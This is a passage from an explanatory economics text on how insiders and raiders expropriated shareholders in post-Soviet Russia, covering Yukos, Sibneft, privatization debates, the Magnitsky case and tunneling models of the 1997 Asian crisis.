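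These tactics were common. Dyck and his co-authors reviewed the weekly bulletins in which Troika Dialog, a Russian investment bank, reported corporate actions that might harm outside investors. After removing repeats, minor matters, government actions and unclear cases, they had 98 serious potential violations between late 1998 and mid-2002. Some companies refused to let shareholders vote or threatened them with prison. Others sold shares to insiders at deep discounts, exchanged shares with subsidiaries on poor terms, or used bankruptcy proceedings to hand assets to chosen creditors. Companies made major concessions, such as reversing the decision or changing the chief executive, in only 11 of the 98 cases, though others offered partial redress. Troika stopped publishing the bulletin in July 2002 after heavy lobbying by its own clients.

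The sample shows that many companies besides Yukos used the same methods. It cannot show how often Russian companies in general robbed their shareholders, because it leans towards companies that investment bankers followed. Khodorkovsky changed course in late 1999 and promised proper regard for minority shareholders, according to Institutional Investor's *Russian evolution*.

### Sibneft and the records of Bank Menatep

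Sibneft was another oil holding company privatized through loans for shares, and the businessman Boris Berezovsky was among those who controlled it. According to the 1999 draft, profit at its main production subsidiary, Noyabrskneftegaz, fell from $600 million to zero under Sibneft's control. An investor who kept a 10% stake in Noyabrskneftegaz throughout would have seen their share of the profit fall from $60 million to nothing.

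Lower oil prices or higher taxes could have caused part of this fall, but transfer pricing would have had the same effect if Sibneft made its subsidiary sell oil at cost. Outside shareholders would lose one year's profit if Sibneft kept the price there for a year. But if investors expected it to do so indefinitely, the shares would be worth little beyond the chance that Sibneft would one day offer to buy them.

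To trace such profits, investigators needed records from the companies and banks that had handled the money. Bank Menatep collapsed after the 1998 financial crisis, and in 1999, according to the draft, a truck carrying most of its recent records went off a bridge into a river. Whether or not the accident was genuine, creditors lost evidence that could have shown where the bank's money had gone. The loss is also one reason why estimates of what insiders took usually come from outsiders comparing published revenue with market prices rather than from payment records.

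### How much of the lost value was theft?

Oil company shares fell 98 to 99 percent, according to the 1999 draft. Fox and Heller cite a 98 percent fall at Russia's second largest oil company and blame it only partly on poor corporate governance. In August 1998, between the market's peak and its bottom, the Russian government defaulted on its debts and the rouble plunged.

One way to allow for the crash is to compare these shares with other large Russian companies. Fox and Heller cite three big holdings, Sidanko Oil, Svyazinvest (a telecommunications company) and Norilsk Nickel, whose combined value fell 88 percent, from a peak of about $31 billion in October 1997 to $3.8 billion in early 1999. The three holdings together kept about 12 percent of their peak value, while a share that fell by 98 to 99 percent kept 1 to 2 percent. Relative to the three holdings, that share lost between 84 and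 92 percent.

This range is rough and could be too high or too low. Insiders may also have been stealing from the three holdings, in which case the comparison understates the theft. But by Khodorkovsky's account, oil sold for $8 a barrel in 1998 and cost Yukos $12 to produce, so even an honestly run oil company's share price would probably have fallen further than a telephone company's. The dates of the share price falls may also differ.

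Fox and Heller note that in April 1995 the stock market valued a barrel of oil in the ground at 10 cents if a Russian company owned it and at $5.50 if a Western company did. This was three years before the default and several months before the first loans-for-shares auction, so neither had caused the gap. Investors were allowing for the theft they expected, but also for political risk, and for costs and price controls that would have burdened an honestly run company too.

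How much of the gap was due to theft depends on how much the other causes explain. If they would have cut the value of an honestly run company's oil to half the Western price, or $2.75 a barrel, then at 10 cents a barrel shareholders lost 96 percent of the honest value to actual or expected theft. If the other causes would have cut the value by nine-tenths, to 55 cents, the loss from theft was 82 percent. The loss was near-total, meaning at least 90 percent, if the other causes would have cut the value by no more than about 82 percent. Fox and Heller also cite an estimate that Russian oil was worth about a twentieth of Western oil, which is a much smaller gap. On that estimate, the loss was near-total only if the other causes would have cut the value by no more than half.

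Black and his co-authors made the same kind of comparison in their 1999 draft for a group of large Russian companies with a combined market value of $20.8 billion. At the multiples that investors paid for similar Western companies, such as the price per barrel of reserves, the Russian companies would have been worth $2,754 billion, or 132 times as much.

The $2,754 billion is too high an estimate of what the companies would be worth if honestly run. It is 21 times the roughly $130 billion that Russia's 200 largest companies were worth together at the market's peak in 1997. The draft also valued a barrel of reserves at $13, more than twice the Western figure that Fox and Heller cite. Scaling the total down in that proportion would bring it to about $1,165 billion, and market value would still be less than 2 percent of it. But this adjustment does not account for price controls. A gas company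 that has to sell cheaply to Russian households and factories cannot earn what a Western company would from the same reserves, even if its managers are honest.

Some of the missing value was lost to waste. Fox and Heller complain that writers on Russia seldom say whether bad management or theft ruined a particular company. They cite an investment banker who found $100 million of new Austrian equipment at the Volga Paper Company, still in dusty crates. Estimating the missing value by comparing Russian companies with Western ones counts such waste together with theft.

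Investors who feared the state were also right. President Putin's government seized Yukos after the company had begun to treat its outside shareholders better. Some of the discount on Russian oil shares in the 1990s was therefore a reasonable response to the risk of state seizure, which honest management would not have removed.

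## Why Russian privatization ended in expropriation: the competing explanations

The Russian oil companies show how insiders took value from other shareholders, but not why so many insiders could. *After the Big Bang?* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2004) reports that Russia had turned 14,000 medium and large state enterprises, or 70 percent of its industry, into joint-stock companies by July 1994. Russia adopted laws to protect shareholders only in 1995 and 1996, and enforced them very weakly. Economists and lawyers still disagree about whether privatizing before protecting shareholders caused the expropriation.

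### Controls first or owners first

Black, Kraakman and Tarassova believe that weak controls on self-dealing helped dishonest people become owners, who then had the money to keep the controls weak. Without such controls, a controlling stake is worth more to a dishonest owner than to an honest one. In the model of the first section, if a firm is worth 100 and k is 1, an honest buyer would pay up to 50 for half of it, while a buyer who planned to tunnel would pay up to 62.5. In a passage that Hoff and Stiglitz quote, Black and his co-authors report that company managers and "kleptocrats" successfully opposed a strong securities commission and tighter rules on self-dealing.

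Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, worried more about politicians. In their view, state firms were inefficient because the inefficiency suited politicians, who subsidized firms that kept surplus workers or built plants in the wrong places. Private ownership raises the subsidy that politicians have to offer. If laying off surplus workers would add $10 million a year to a firm's profits, a manager without shares might keep them in return for a small subsidy, but one who owns a fifth of the firm would lose $2 million a year by keeping them. Boycko and his co-authors conceded that many Polish state firms had begun to restructure without changing owners, but thought this would not work in Russia, where politicians still had plenty of money to spend on influence.

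Their case for speed was political. They argued that ordinary people could see how they would benefit from free or cheap shares, but not from price rises and budget cuts, so a fast program would win support for the other reforms. They also thought that politics already slowed privatization so much that any further delay would end it, and that private owners would resist state interference in their firms. Shleifer and Vishny later added that these owners would lobby for institutions to protect their property, so good laws would follow privatization.

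Delaying privatization also did harm if insiders were already looting state firms. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, argues that both the bankers and the Soviet-era managers stripped state-controlled companies to raise the money to buy shares, which was a reason to privatize sooner. He cites the airline Aeroflot, whose assets shrank between 1997 and 2002, and the economist Anders Åslund's account of managers diverting assets from Gazprom. But the state only partly owned these companies, so they are better evidence that theft can happen despite a large state stake than that it began before privatization. Treisman's example of Yukos is stronger because in 1995, before Khodorkovsky took over, its main production unit was selling its oil through a network of gangsters.

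Private ownership did not end the theft either. Fox and Heller record that Dmitry Vasiliev, who had helped run the privatization and was by then Russia's chief securities regulator, said in December 1998 that company directors' excessive power made it possible to steal company assets.

### Why owners might not want the law

Hoff and Stiglitz doubt that private owners will necessarily demand better laws. In their model, everyone who controls a firm either builds it up or strips it. An owner who builds wants courts that enforce his contracts and protect his investment. An owner who strips has no use for such courts, and they may get in his way. Let π be the probability that the rule of law arrives. Building is worth V_L to the owner with the rule of law and V_N without it, and stripping is worth S_L or S_N. He builds if

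πV_L + (1 − π)V_N > πS_L + (1 − π)S_N.

But π depends on how many owners support the rule of law, and therefore on how many of them build.

Suppose that 100 people each control a firm. Building up the firm is worth $100 million to its owner if the rule of law arrives and $25 million if it doesn't. Stripping its assets is worth $30 million to 20 of the owners, $60 million to another 60, and $90 million to the last 20, whether or not the rule of law arrives. Only the owners who build support the rule of law, and the chance that it arrives equals the share of owners who support it.

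If the owners expect 80 supporters, building is worth $85 million on average (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 25). Everyone except the twenty owners who are best at stripping then builds, so there are indeed 80 supporters. If they expect only 20 supporters, building is worth $40 million, so the sixty owners in the middle strip and there are indeed only 20 supporters. Both outcomes are stable equilibria, meaning that no owner can gain by switching alone. The tipping point is about 47 supporters. If the owners expect fewer than that, support falls to 20, and if they expect more, it rises to 80. Each of the sixty in the middle is $25 million better off with 80 supporters than with 20, but none of them can bring that about alone.

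Hoff and Stiglitz also give an example in which the good outcome, where every owner builds, is unstable. Building is worth 1 with the rule of law and ¼ without it. The value of stripping ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across owners, and the chance of the rule of law is the square of the proportion of owners who support it. If everyone builds, nobody gains by stripping. But if 1 percent of owners strip, the chance of the rule of law falls to 98 percent and the value of building to 0.985, so 1.5 percent of owners now prefer to strip. That lowers the chance again, and the process continues until two-thirds of owners are stripping and the chance of the rule of law is one in nine.

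Several features of Russia in the 1990s made asset stripping more attractive. Oil and metals were easy to sell abroad, and high interest rates reduced the value of future profits. Free movement of capital let asset strippers exploit weak Russian courts and then keep their money abroad, where foreign courts protected it.

Hoff and Stiglitz compare 14 post-communist countries, using a 1999 survey that asked firms whether they trusted the legal system to uphold their contract and property rights. An average of 68 percent of firms lacked that trust in countries where fuel and minerals made up more than a fifth of exports, compared with 40 percent where they made up less than a tenth. Hoff and Stiglitz warn that the sample is too small for reliable conclusions and that causation could run the other way, because weak law holds back manufacturing, which depends more on contracts than mining does.

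Russia's richest owners eventually asked for better laws. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) report in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* that these owners took over the country's industrial lobby in 2000 and campaigned for competent courts, lower taxes and a reformed bureaucracy. This is partly what Shleifer and Vishny had predicted. But the lobby's main successes were lower taxes, freer movement of capital and land reform. The car industry also won prohibitive tariffs on older imported cars. Guriev and Rachinsky conclude that the tycoons worked to reduce their own costs but did not lobby for other entrepreneurs to get the same benefits.

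The timing of this change suggests a weakness in the model. Hoff and Stiglitz treat building and stripping as alternatives, but an owner can first take the minority shareholders' stake and then build up the firm. By 2003, when one of these tycoons was a firm's largest owner, he controlled 79 percent of it on average. If his cash-flow rights were as large, he had little left to gain from tunneling and much to lose if someone else took the firm. Some owners may have begun to want the rule of law because they had already expropriated the other shareholders.

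### Badly drawn firms and shares for insiders

Weak courts and secretive companies cannot by themselves explain why Russia did worse than other post-communist countries, because those countries had the same problems. Fox and Heller put more weight on two starting conditions in Russia. The government privatized firms with untenable boundaries and gave many of the shares to insiders.

Suppose a company consists of a profitable mine and a smelter that uses up more value than it produces. Closing the smelter would make the company richer, but the smelter's managers and workers would lose their jobs. If they hold enough votes, they can keep it open unless the others pay them to accept the closure, and they may not trust a promise of payment. The insiders as a group then lose money, even though each is looking after his own interests.

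Bad boundaries therefore explain waste better than theft. The allocation of shares to insiders is more closely connected with theft, because it left outside owners with little power or information. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, surveyed 148 Russian voucher funds that held shares in about 5,000 privatized firms. The funds sought board seats and offered the firms services, but they had extremely poor access to information and could rarely replace a manager.

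In *Property Rights in Context*, Woodruff (2003) compares how Russia and Poland privatized their firms. Russia used much the same method everywhere and discouraged managers, workers, suppliers and customers from negotiating with one another. This left them to fight over the property, and the winners could gain a great deal. In Poland, a firm could generally be privatized only after these groups had agreed on its future, so anyone who attacked another's property rights risked losing the benefits of the agreement. Woodruff likens breaking company law in Poland to driving on the wrong side of the road, which few people would do even without police, and breaking it in Russia to speeding. Russia would therefore have had more violations even if both countries had enforced the law equally strictly.

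Expropriation did not require giving shares to insiders, however. Czech vouchers put many firms under the influence of outside investment funds, and some fund managers looted them. The bankers who won Yukos and Sibneft were also outsiders.

### How much did the loans-for-shares sales matter?

Treisman thinks critics have exaggerated the harm done by the loans-for-shares sales. The sales involved stakes in only 12 companies, worth between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion at market prices, or 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market. The Gazprom shares that the government gave away for vouchers were worth about $2.5 billion.

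He also compared what the buyers paid with share prices in October 1995. Khodorkovsky's group bought its Yukos stake at a 45 percent discount, and the discount at Sibneft was 16 percent. The average discount in privatizations in ten other emerging markets was about 34 percent. The largest discounts, 89 percent at LUKoil and 69 percent at Surgutneftegaz, went to Soviet-era managers who already ran those companies.

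Those share prices reflected the fear of tunneling, so they probably understate how cheap the stakes were. The prices were also for small holdings, which gave no control over the company.

Treisman's other main argument is that the bankers' companies later did well. The investment figures in this table are sums of his figures for individual companies and cover spending on finding and producing oil.

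| Who controlled the companies | Growth in oil output, 1999–2003 | Investment, 1998 | Investment, 1999 | Investment, January–October 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers | 62% (Yukos, Sibneft, Sidanko) | $661 million (Yukos, Sibneft) | $165 million | $1,583 million |
| Soviet-era managers (LUKoil, Surgutneftegaz) | 46% | $1,074 million | $857 million | $1,716 million |
| The state (Rosneft, Tatneft, Bashneft) | 15% | – | – | – |

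Private companies increased their output faster than state companies. But Yukos and Sibneft, which bankers controlled, cut their investment by 75 percent in 1999, while the two companies under Soviet-era managers cut theirs by only 20 percent. Some of the later growth at Yukos and Sibneft may therefore have been a recovery from the bankers' own neglect. Treisman also reports that pretax profits at Yukos rose 36-fold between 1996 and 2001, but ending transfer pricing would have raised profits even if oil production had not increased.

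Guriev and Rachinsky studied a much wider range of companies, tracing the owners of about 1,700 large firms in the summer of 2003. They found that 22 business groups controlled 39 percent of the sample's sales. Most of these groups had not built their fortunes through loans for shares. They then compared productivity growth at about 1,000 industrial firms between 2001 and 2002, using sales growth adjusted for changes in each firm's workforce and capital and for its industry and region. Productivity grew about 8 percentage points more in the tycoons' firms than in firms with other private Russian owners, with a margin of error from about 1 to 15 points. In foreign-owned firms it grew about 11 points more.

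They found no significant difference in earlier years. They had ownership data for only one point in time, so the tycoons may have bought firms that were already about to grow. Political connections may also explain part of the tycoons' advantage, and some of the growth in sales could have come from more honest accounting, as with Yukos's profits.

None of this shows whether privatized firms did better than they would have under the state. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006) addressed that question in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* by following initially state-owned manufacturing firms in four countries. If governments sell their best firms first, private firms will look more productive even if the sale changes nothing, so the researchers controlled for pre-existing differences between firms. Using their preferred method, which gives each firm its own growth trend, they estimate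 that majority privatization raised productivity by 15 percent in Romania, 8 percent in Hungary and 2 percent in Ukraine. In a 2005 working paper, Brown and colleagues estimate that it lowered productivity by 3 percent in Russia, where gains under domestic owners took five years to appear.

The choice of method greatly changes the estimates for Romania and Hungary but hardly affects those for Ukraine and Russia. In *Does Privatization Raise Productivity?*, Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2005) allowed for each firm's usual level of productivity but not for its own trend, and got 28 percent for Romania, 22 percent for Hungary, 3 percent for Ukraine and −4 percent for Russia. Russian privatization therefore seems to have done little for the average manufacturer's productivity in its early years, although the study leaves out oil companies and does not measure how much minority shareholders lost.

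### Would a slower privatization have gone better?

Better records could settle some of these disagreements, such as how much insiders stole before privatization and how much of the later growth was recovery. The dispute over speed is harder to settle because it depends on what would have happened if Russia had privatized more slowly. Treisman agrees with the critics that the auctions appeared corrupt and that the winners then did all they could to squeeze out minority shareholders.

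For the oil companies, at least, a slower course was politically possible. Parliament had banned the sale of state shares in them in 1995, and the government used loans for shares partly to get around the ban. But if it had obeyed, the companies would have stayed under managers who, by Treisman's account, were already diverting assets. Those managers would also have made it very hard to build controls first. The original plan for loans for shares covered 43 companies, and the managers of most of them got their companies removed.

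Ukraine, which privatized later than Russia and also did badly, offers a rough test of whether delay helps. In the 1999 survey, 75 percent of firms in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan said they did not trust the legal system to uphold their rights. In the six economies where firms trusted it least, a group that almost certainly included Ukraine, output fell by more than 30 percent between 1989 and 2000. Ukraine's productivity gain from privatization was close to zero. These figures do not measure tunneling, and output fell for many reasons, but they give no sign that waiting helped.

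This counts against the idea that Russia only needed more time. It is weaker evidence against Black and his co-authors, who wanted the government to establish controls on self-dealing before it sold large firms. Ukraine waited without building a legal system that its firms trusted, so we cannot tell from its experience what would have happened if Russia had built one.

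## Taking Russian firms with forged papers and bought court rulings

Around 1999, some Russians began taking firms in which they owned little or nothing. They used forged documents, bribes to officials and sometimes armed men to have themselves recorded as the owners, and often sold off the firms' assets. Russians call this *reiderstvo*, from the English "raider", although American corporate raiders buy their shares. The people who emptied Czech funds and Russian oil companies, by contrast, had a valid right to run them. Even when Yukos's subsidiaries kept outside shareholders from voting in 1999, nobody disputed that those shareholders owned their shares.

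Insiders who tunnel abuse a valid right to control a firm, while raiders corrupt the record of who holds that right. A raider can therefore take a firm even from a sole owner who runs it himself, though no one could take it from him by tunneling.

### How a raid worked

*Threats to Property Rights in Russia* (Gans-Morse, 2012) describes several ways raiders seized firms. Until a reform in 2002, they could buy a healthy firm's debts, force it into bankruptcy through loopholes in the law, and bribe a judge to appoint a friendly trustee. Others forged the firm's internal documents, or paid officials to create a second set, and used them to claim a majority of the shares or install a new board. Some sued the firm before a corrupt judge, who awarded them its assets as compensation.

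Each official record made the next one easier to get. Suppose a forged resolution names a new director of a bakery. Once the company registry lists him, he can sign for the bakery and admit in court to a debt it never owed. The judge orders the bakery to pay. When the old director calls the police, they find a court order against the bakery and a register that no longer lists him. The new director then sells the bakery's building, and the buyer can say he dealt with the owner's registered representative.

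Only the first step in this invented example requires an official to commit a crime, or perhaps just to be careless. The judge and the police may believe the papers are real. *Corporate Raiding and the Role of the State in Russia* (Rochlitz 2013) collects real cases in which some judges had taken bribes and others had not realized that the documents were false. Meanwhile, the owner has to challenge the register entry, the judgment and the sale while the property keeps changing hands. Firestone's *Armed injustice* describes the law as the raider's sword and shield, because it turns the victim into a defendant and lets the raider claim that he is only enforcing his rights.

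A court order could help a raider even if it was later reversed. In 2007, raiders justified occupying a cement plant in the Siberian city of Angarsk with search warrants issued by small, distant courts. Several of the courts reversed their decisions when they discovered the fraud, but by then the raiders were inside. A fictitious lawsuit could also lead a court to freeze all of a company's shares. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Hostile Takeovers Russian Style*, this kept the company from defending itself properly because it could not make large deals or raise money.

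Resale made a raid still harder to undo. The law often protects a buyer who paid for property without knowing that the seller had no right to it, so a raider could try to gain that protection by selling to a company he secretly owned. The law firm White & Case describes a dispute over premises in which the buyer was an offshore company and the other side had no legal way to find out who owned it. A Russian court panel decided that the offshore company therefore had to prove it was not connected with another company in the dispute. Such a rule removes much of the advantage of secrecy if the judge is honest.

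In 2004, local police opened an investigation of the owner of Plutos, a meat processing factory in Moscow. They obtained the company's documents from him and soon dropped the charges. Six months later, raiders used those documents to take over the factory. The raiders or later owners resold the company six times in three months, sold its premises and equipment, and dissolved it before a court could hear the case.

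A raider may own the whole firm on paper, but only until a court reverses his ownership, and in the controller's dilemma so short a horizon favours stripping. Suppose a factory is worth $15 million as a business, while its land and machines would fetch $6 million separately. A raider who expects to lose the factory within a year will sell it off, gaining $6 million while the original owners lose $15 million. The formula for how much an insider takes seems to predict instead that a raider who owns the whole firm would take nothing, because he would only be taking from himself.

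Raiders who expected to keep a factory had less reason to destroy it, though the original owners still lost their firms. Rochlitz says some of the early raids helped large industrial groups complete their holdings and eventually led to restructuring, much as a Western takeover might.

### From gangs to officials

Nobody knows how many raids there were. Experts and officials gave figures as high as 70,000 a year for the whole country, while the Interior Ministry had 346 criminal cases under investigation in 2005. In Moscow, the city prosecutor counted 53 cases in 2006, but a city deputy quoted in Firestone's *Criminal Corporate Raiding in Russia* (2008) put the number at 300 a year. Firestone also cites the Interior Ministry's estimate that raiders made about 120 billion roubles a year (roughly $5 billion at the time) from the few cases it investigated. The numbers are unclear partly because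 the criminal code had no separate offence of raiding. *Corporate Raiding in Russia*, by the British research institute RUSI, criticises the code for grouping the problems facing businesses under broad articles.

Rochlitz therefore searched the archives of more than 2,400 Russian media outlets. He counted a case only if two independent sources confirmed that the attackers had used illegal methods to try to take property from its owners. He read about 1,500 articles and found 312 cases from 1999 to 2010, with a peak in 2005 and 2006.

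State agencies illegally helped the raiders, or started the raid themselves, in 37 percent of the cases before 2003 and 61 percent from 2003 on. Over the whole period, the state took part in 53 percent of cases: courts and prosecutors in 21 percent, the security services in 19 percent, tax agencies in 17 percent, local and regional administrations in 15 percent and other regulators in 8 percent. These shares add up to 80 percent because more than one agency often took part in the same raid.

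In the early 2000s, raiders mostly attacked old Soviet factories, and the average target had about 3,000 employees. From 2005 on, the average was about 750, and raiders had moved on to shops, restaurants, transport firms and builders, many of them founded after communism. By then, large industrial groups had bought or seized many of the factories and could defend them.

Newspapers are an imperfect record of this shift. Rochlitz found more raids in regions with a freer press, which probably means many raids elsewhere went unreported. Russian papers also wrote much more about raiding and corruption as the decade went on. If journalists became more willing to accuse officials, that alone would have raised the state's share of raids in his data.

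Gans-Morse found a similar change by comparing two surveys of firms. In a 1997 survey of 221 managers by another researcher, about two in five had experienced violent extortion or threats of force at least sometimes. In Gans-Morse's own 2010 survey of 301 firms in eight cities, fewer than one in twenty had. But a quarter of the firms in the 2010 survey said a government agency had violated their rights when collecting fines or other payments, and nearly 6 percent said the authorities had charged them with crimes they did not commit. The surveys covered different firms, and neither could include firms that gangsters had ruined by 1997. But the number of businesspeople murdered in the region around Moscow also fell, from 217 in 1997 to 33 in 2005.

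False charges became a way of taking firms. An owner in jail could not defend his company, and might sell it cheaply to get out. Gans-Morse cites a study by Volkov, Paneyakh and Titayev, who reasoned that officers who only wanted to frighten a businessman would open cases they could not win. In 2007, just 10 to 15 percent of fraud and embezzlement cases led to a sentence, compared with 90 percent of murder cases. Fraud is harder to prove than murder, which explains part of the gap. But police opened 9,000 money-laundering cases in 2007, up from about 600 in 2003, and the crime itself is unlikely to have grown fifteenfold.

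Gans-Morse argues that Russian courts were still useful to honest firms. Between 60 and 70 percent of lawsuits between companies were about unpaid bills and broken contracts, and most were too small to be worth a bribe. When he asked firms how they would defend an asset against a competitor, they ranked lawyers and the commercial courts first and gangsters last. About 14 percent admitted using informal connections in court in the previous three years. The courts' usefulness in ordinary disputes may even have helped raiders, because a bought ruling is more valuable when people generally obey rulings.

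One explanation for why officials took over raiding is that they learned it from the raiders. Former policemen and secret service officers worked for the raiding agencies and paid old colleagues for help. According to two Russian writers whom Rochlitz cites, serving officers then used what they knew about the raids to blackmail the raiders into working for them. Another explanation is the state's attack on Yukos in 2003. One businesswoman told Gans-Morse that, after the attack, every official was looking for his "own little Yukos".

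Rochlitz also found that raids were more common in regions where the Kremlin's candidates won more votes and where there were more signs of election fraud. He suggests that Moscow tolerated theft by regional officials who delivered votes, though he has no direct evidence of this. Regions whose governors had served longer had fewer raids, though this result is only weakly significant. It fits the controller's dilemma, because a governor who expects to stay has more to gain from a growing local economy than from one quick seizure.

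The government tried to stop some of this. A law of April 2010 barred pre-trial detention for businesspeople accused of fraud and similar offences, and the number of money-laundering cases fell from 8,800 in 2009 to 1,800 in 2010. A bill that year proposed up to seven years in prison for raiders. Lawyers quoted in EPAM Law's *Kremlin Tightens Screws on Corporate Raiders* (2010) warned that corrupt officials might use it against rightful shareholders, a reasonable fear since the police were among the raiders. About a decade later, Shelley's *Reiderstvo 2.0* still described a raiding "pandemic".

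### The Hermitage subsidiaries and Sergei Magnitsky

Hermitage was the largest foreign investment fund in Russia in the mid-2000s, and William Browder headed its Moscow office. The European Court of Human Rights judgment *Case of Magnitskiy and Others v. Russia* (2019) describes how the fund lost three of its Russian subsidiaries. The three companies had paid 5.4 billion roubles (about $230 million) in tax in 2006.

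On 4 June 2007, police investigating a different company searched the offices of Hermitage's advisers and of Firestone Duncan, the firm that handled the subsidiaries' legal and accounting work. They took company seals and documents unrelated to their investigation, and the chief investigator refused to return them. On 30 July, a commercial court transferred the three subsidiaries to a new owner without Hermitage's knowledge. Hermitage found out in October, when a company called Logos Plus wrote that it was claiming billions of roubles from the subsidiaries. Sergei Magnitsky, who ran Firestone Duncan's tax practice in Moscow, checked the state register and found that it now listed a company named Pluton as their owner.

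Hermitage's lawyers complained to the authorities and accused police officers of using the seized seals and documents for the fraud. On 11 December, the Prosecutor General's office declined to investigate. That month, the subsidiaries' new managers told the tax authorities that the companies had made no profit in 2006 and asked for their tax back. The debts Logos Plus claimed could have wiped out the profit on paper. Tax officials approved the refunds, and the treasury paid out 5.4 billion roubles on 26 December.

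Early in 2008, the money moved through one of the receiving banks to accounts elsewhere. That bank then closed, and the Interior Ministry said that a van carrying its records had crashed and exploded. Russian courts overturned the Logos Plus judgments in January and February and cancelled the ruling that had transferred the companies. But Hermitage's challenges to the entries in the register failed, so it still did not control its subsidiaries.

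The thieves needed the companies for their tax history. The $230 million refund came from the treasury, so Russian taxpayers bore the loss. Hermitage's investors would not have had this money even if nobody had stolen the companies, because the subsidiaries had already paid it in tax.

Magnitsky told an investigator in June 2008 that police officers had committed crimes in the affair. In November, police arrested him on suspicion of helping two other companies, both headed by Browder, to evade tax, which he denied. He spent almost a year in detention and died there on 16 November 2009, aged 37. Human Rights Watch (2019) says he had acute pancreatitis and other serious conditions for which he received no treatment. A Russian court posthumously convicted him of tax evasion in 2013.

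In August 2019, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Magnitsky's right to life and had not properly investigated his death. Scottish Legal News' *Russia guilty of litany of ECHR violations against man who died* lists the court's other findings: inhuman conditions, ill-treatment by guards, excessively long detention, and a posthumous trial that was unfair and breached the presumption of innocence. The court rejected the complaint that the original arrest was unlawful, and the BBC's *Magnitsky wins Russian rights battle 10 years after his death* reports that Russia's justice ministry stressed this point. The court ordered Russia to pay his widow and mother €34,000.

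These findings concern how Russia treated Magnitsky and do not establish who organized the refund. Hermitage alleges that an Interior Ministry officer began the attack and that the FSB, the security service, approved it. The forged ownership is better established than who was responsible, because Russia's own courts cancelled the judgments behind it.

### When the state takes the firm

A government can take a firm without forging its shareholder register if its own courts decide who the shareholders are. After police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003, the tax authorities claimed $27 billion from Yukos, which forced it to sell its main production unit and, in 2006, declare bankruptcy. An unknown shell company bought the unit in December 2004, and the state oil company Rosneft soon bought the shell. Russian courts repeatedly upheld the case, so Rochlitz hesitates to call it illegal raiding,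 but the owners still lost the firm.

Other owners sold before the same thing could happen to them. Roman Abramovich sold Sibneft to state-owned Gazprom in 2005. In 2006, Shell gave up control of a large oil and gas project on Sakhalin island while facing proceedings over alleged environmental violations. Majority state-owned companies produced 10 percent of Russia's oil in 2000 and 42 percent in 2008. In 2008, Vladimir Putin publicly accused the steelmaker Mechel of overcharging Russian customers and made a remark that sounded like a threat to its chief executive. The company's shares in New York fell 38 percent, even though the state had taken nothing from it.

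The faults of the 1990s privatizations also gave the state a legal argument against later owners. In 2014, a Russian court ordered the seizure of the shares in Bashneft, one of the country's largest oil companies, on the ground that its privatization had been fraudulent. According to Fortune's *Groundhog Day in Moscow as Russia seizes another privatized oil company* (2014), that privatization had stood for more than ten years.

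## The Asian crisis of 1997–98

When a financial crisis hit East Asia in July 1997, families controlled many of the region's large listed companies. They had been selling shares to outsiders for years, and outsiders kept investing throughout the boom even though the law protected them poorly. Currencies and share prices then collapsed together in Thailand, Indonesia, Korea and elsewhere.

Johnson, Boone and colleagues (1999), in *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis*, suggested how legal weaknesses that had existed for decades could explain a collapse that took months. Where outside owners are poorly protected, insiders take more when a firm's prospects worsen. Bad economic news then lowers the share price both because investors expect the firm to earn less and because they expect insiders to take more.

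### Why insiders take more in bad times

An insider who leaves a dollar in the firm gets a share of whatever that dollar earns. If the firm's investments start to pay less, he gives up less by taking the dollar for himself. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003), in *Propping and Tunneling*, restate the model that Johnson and his co-authors used. A firm has funds I. Its insider takes an amount S and invests the rest, and each dollar invested becomes R dollars. He owns a fraction α of the firm, and k again stands for the obstacles in his way (in the paper, k is the inverse of this). He chooses S to maximize

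αR(I − S) + S − (k/2)S².

One more dollar taken costs him αR in profits and kS in trouble and expense, so he stops when

S = (1 − αR)/k.

When the funds and R both equal 1, this formula is the same as the one for s in the first section. Suppose the insider owns 40 percent of the firm and k is 2. He takes 20 percent of the funds if R is 1.5, and 30 percent if R falls to 1.

The same fall in returns does more damage where k is lower. The table keeps the insider's share at 40 percent and varies only k, the strength of the obstacles to expropriation.

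| Obstacles (k) | Taken when R is 1.5 | Taken when R is 1.0 | Fall in the value of outside owners' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft possible | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 8% | 12% | 36% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 100% | 100% |

When k is 2, extra theft adds less than ten percentage points to a fall that would have been severe anyway. The crisis leaves the outside owners with nothing only in the bottom row, where the insider was already taking two-thirds of the funds in good times.

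### How debt makes it worse

Debt can turn this gradual response into a sudden one, because shareholders receive only what is left after the firm pays its lenders. Friedman and his co-authors show that once returns fall below a certain level, the insider stops caring about his share of the profits, and the amount he takes jumps from (1 − αR)/k to 1/k.

Suppose the firm with a k of 2 owes its lenders 0.65. When R is 1.5, the insider takes 0.20, the firm turns the other 0.80 into 1.20, and 0.55 is left for shareholders after the debt. When R is 1.0, he could take 0.30 and the firm could still pay its debt, but only 0.05 would be left for shareholders, and his share of that would be 0.02. He would end up with 0.23 after the costs of taking. He instead takes 0.50 and lets the firm default, because that leaves him with 0.25 after those costs.

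The outside owners then receive nothing. If the insider had been honest, they would have received 0.21 in the crisis, compared with 0.51 before it. The fall in returns therefore accounts for more than half of their loss, and theft for the rest.

This example has only one period, so it leaves out that an insider who expects the firm to recover may keep it alive instead, as some did with their own money in 1997 and 1998. The example also assumes that lenders cannot stop the insider. Friedman and colleagues note that a bankruptcy in Thailand typically took up to ten years and that creditors seemed to get very little at the end.

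Korean firms' debt averaged 396 percent of equity in 1997, compared with 154 percent in the United States and 193 percent in Japan, according to *The Korean Economic Crisis and Corporate Governance System* (Joh, 2004). Their return on equity had often been lower than the interest rate on loans. Six of the country's thirty largest chaebols, or family-controlled business groups, defaulted in 1997, owing 24 trillion won, or 5.3 percent of gross national product. Three of the six defaulted before July, when the crisis began in the rest of the region, so foreign investors' panic cannot explain those failures.

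### Weak law and deep crashes

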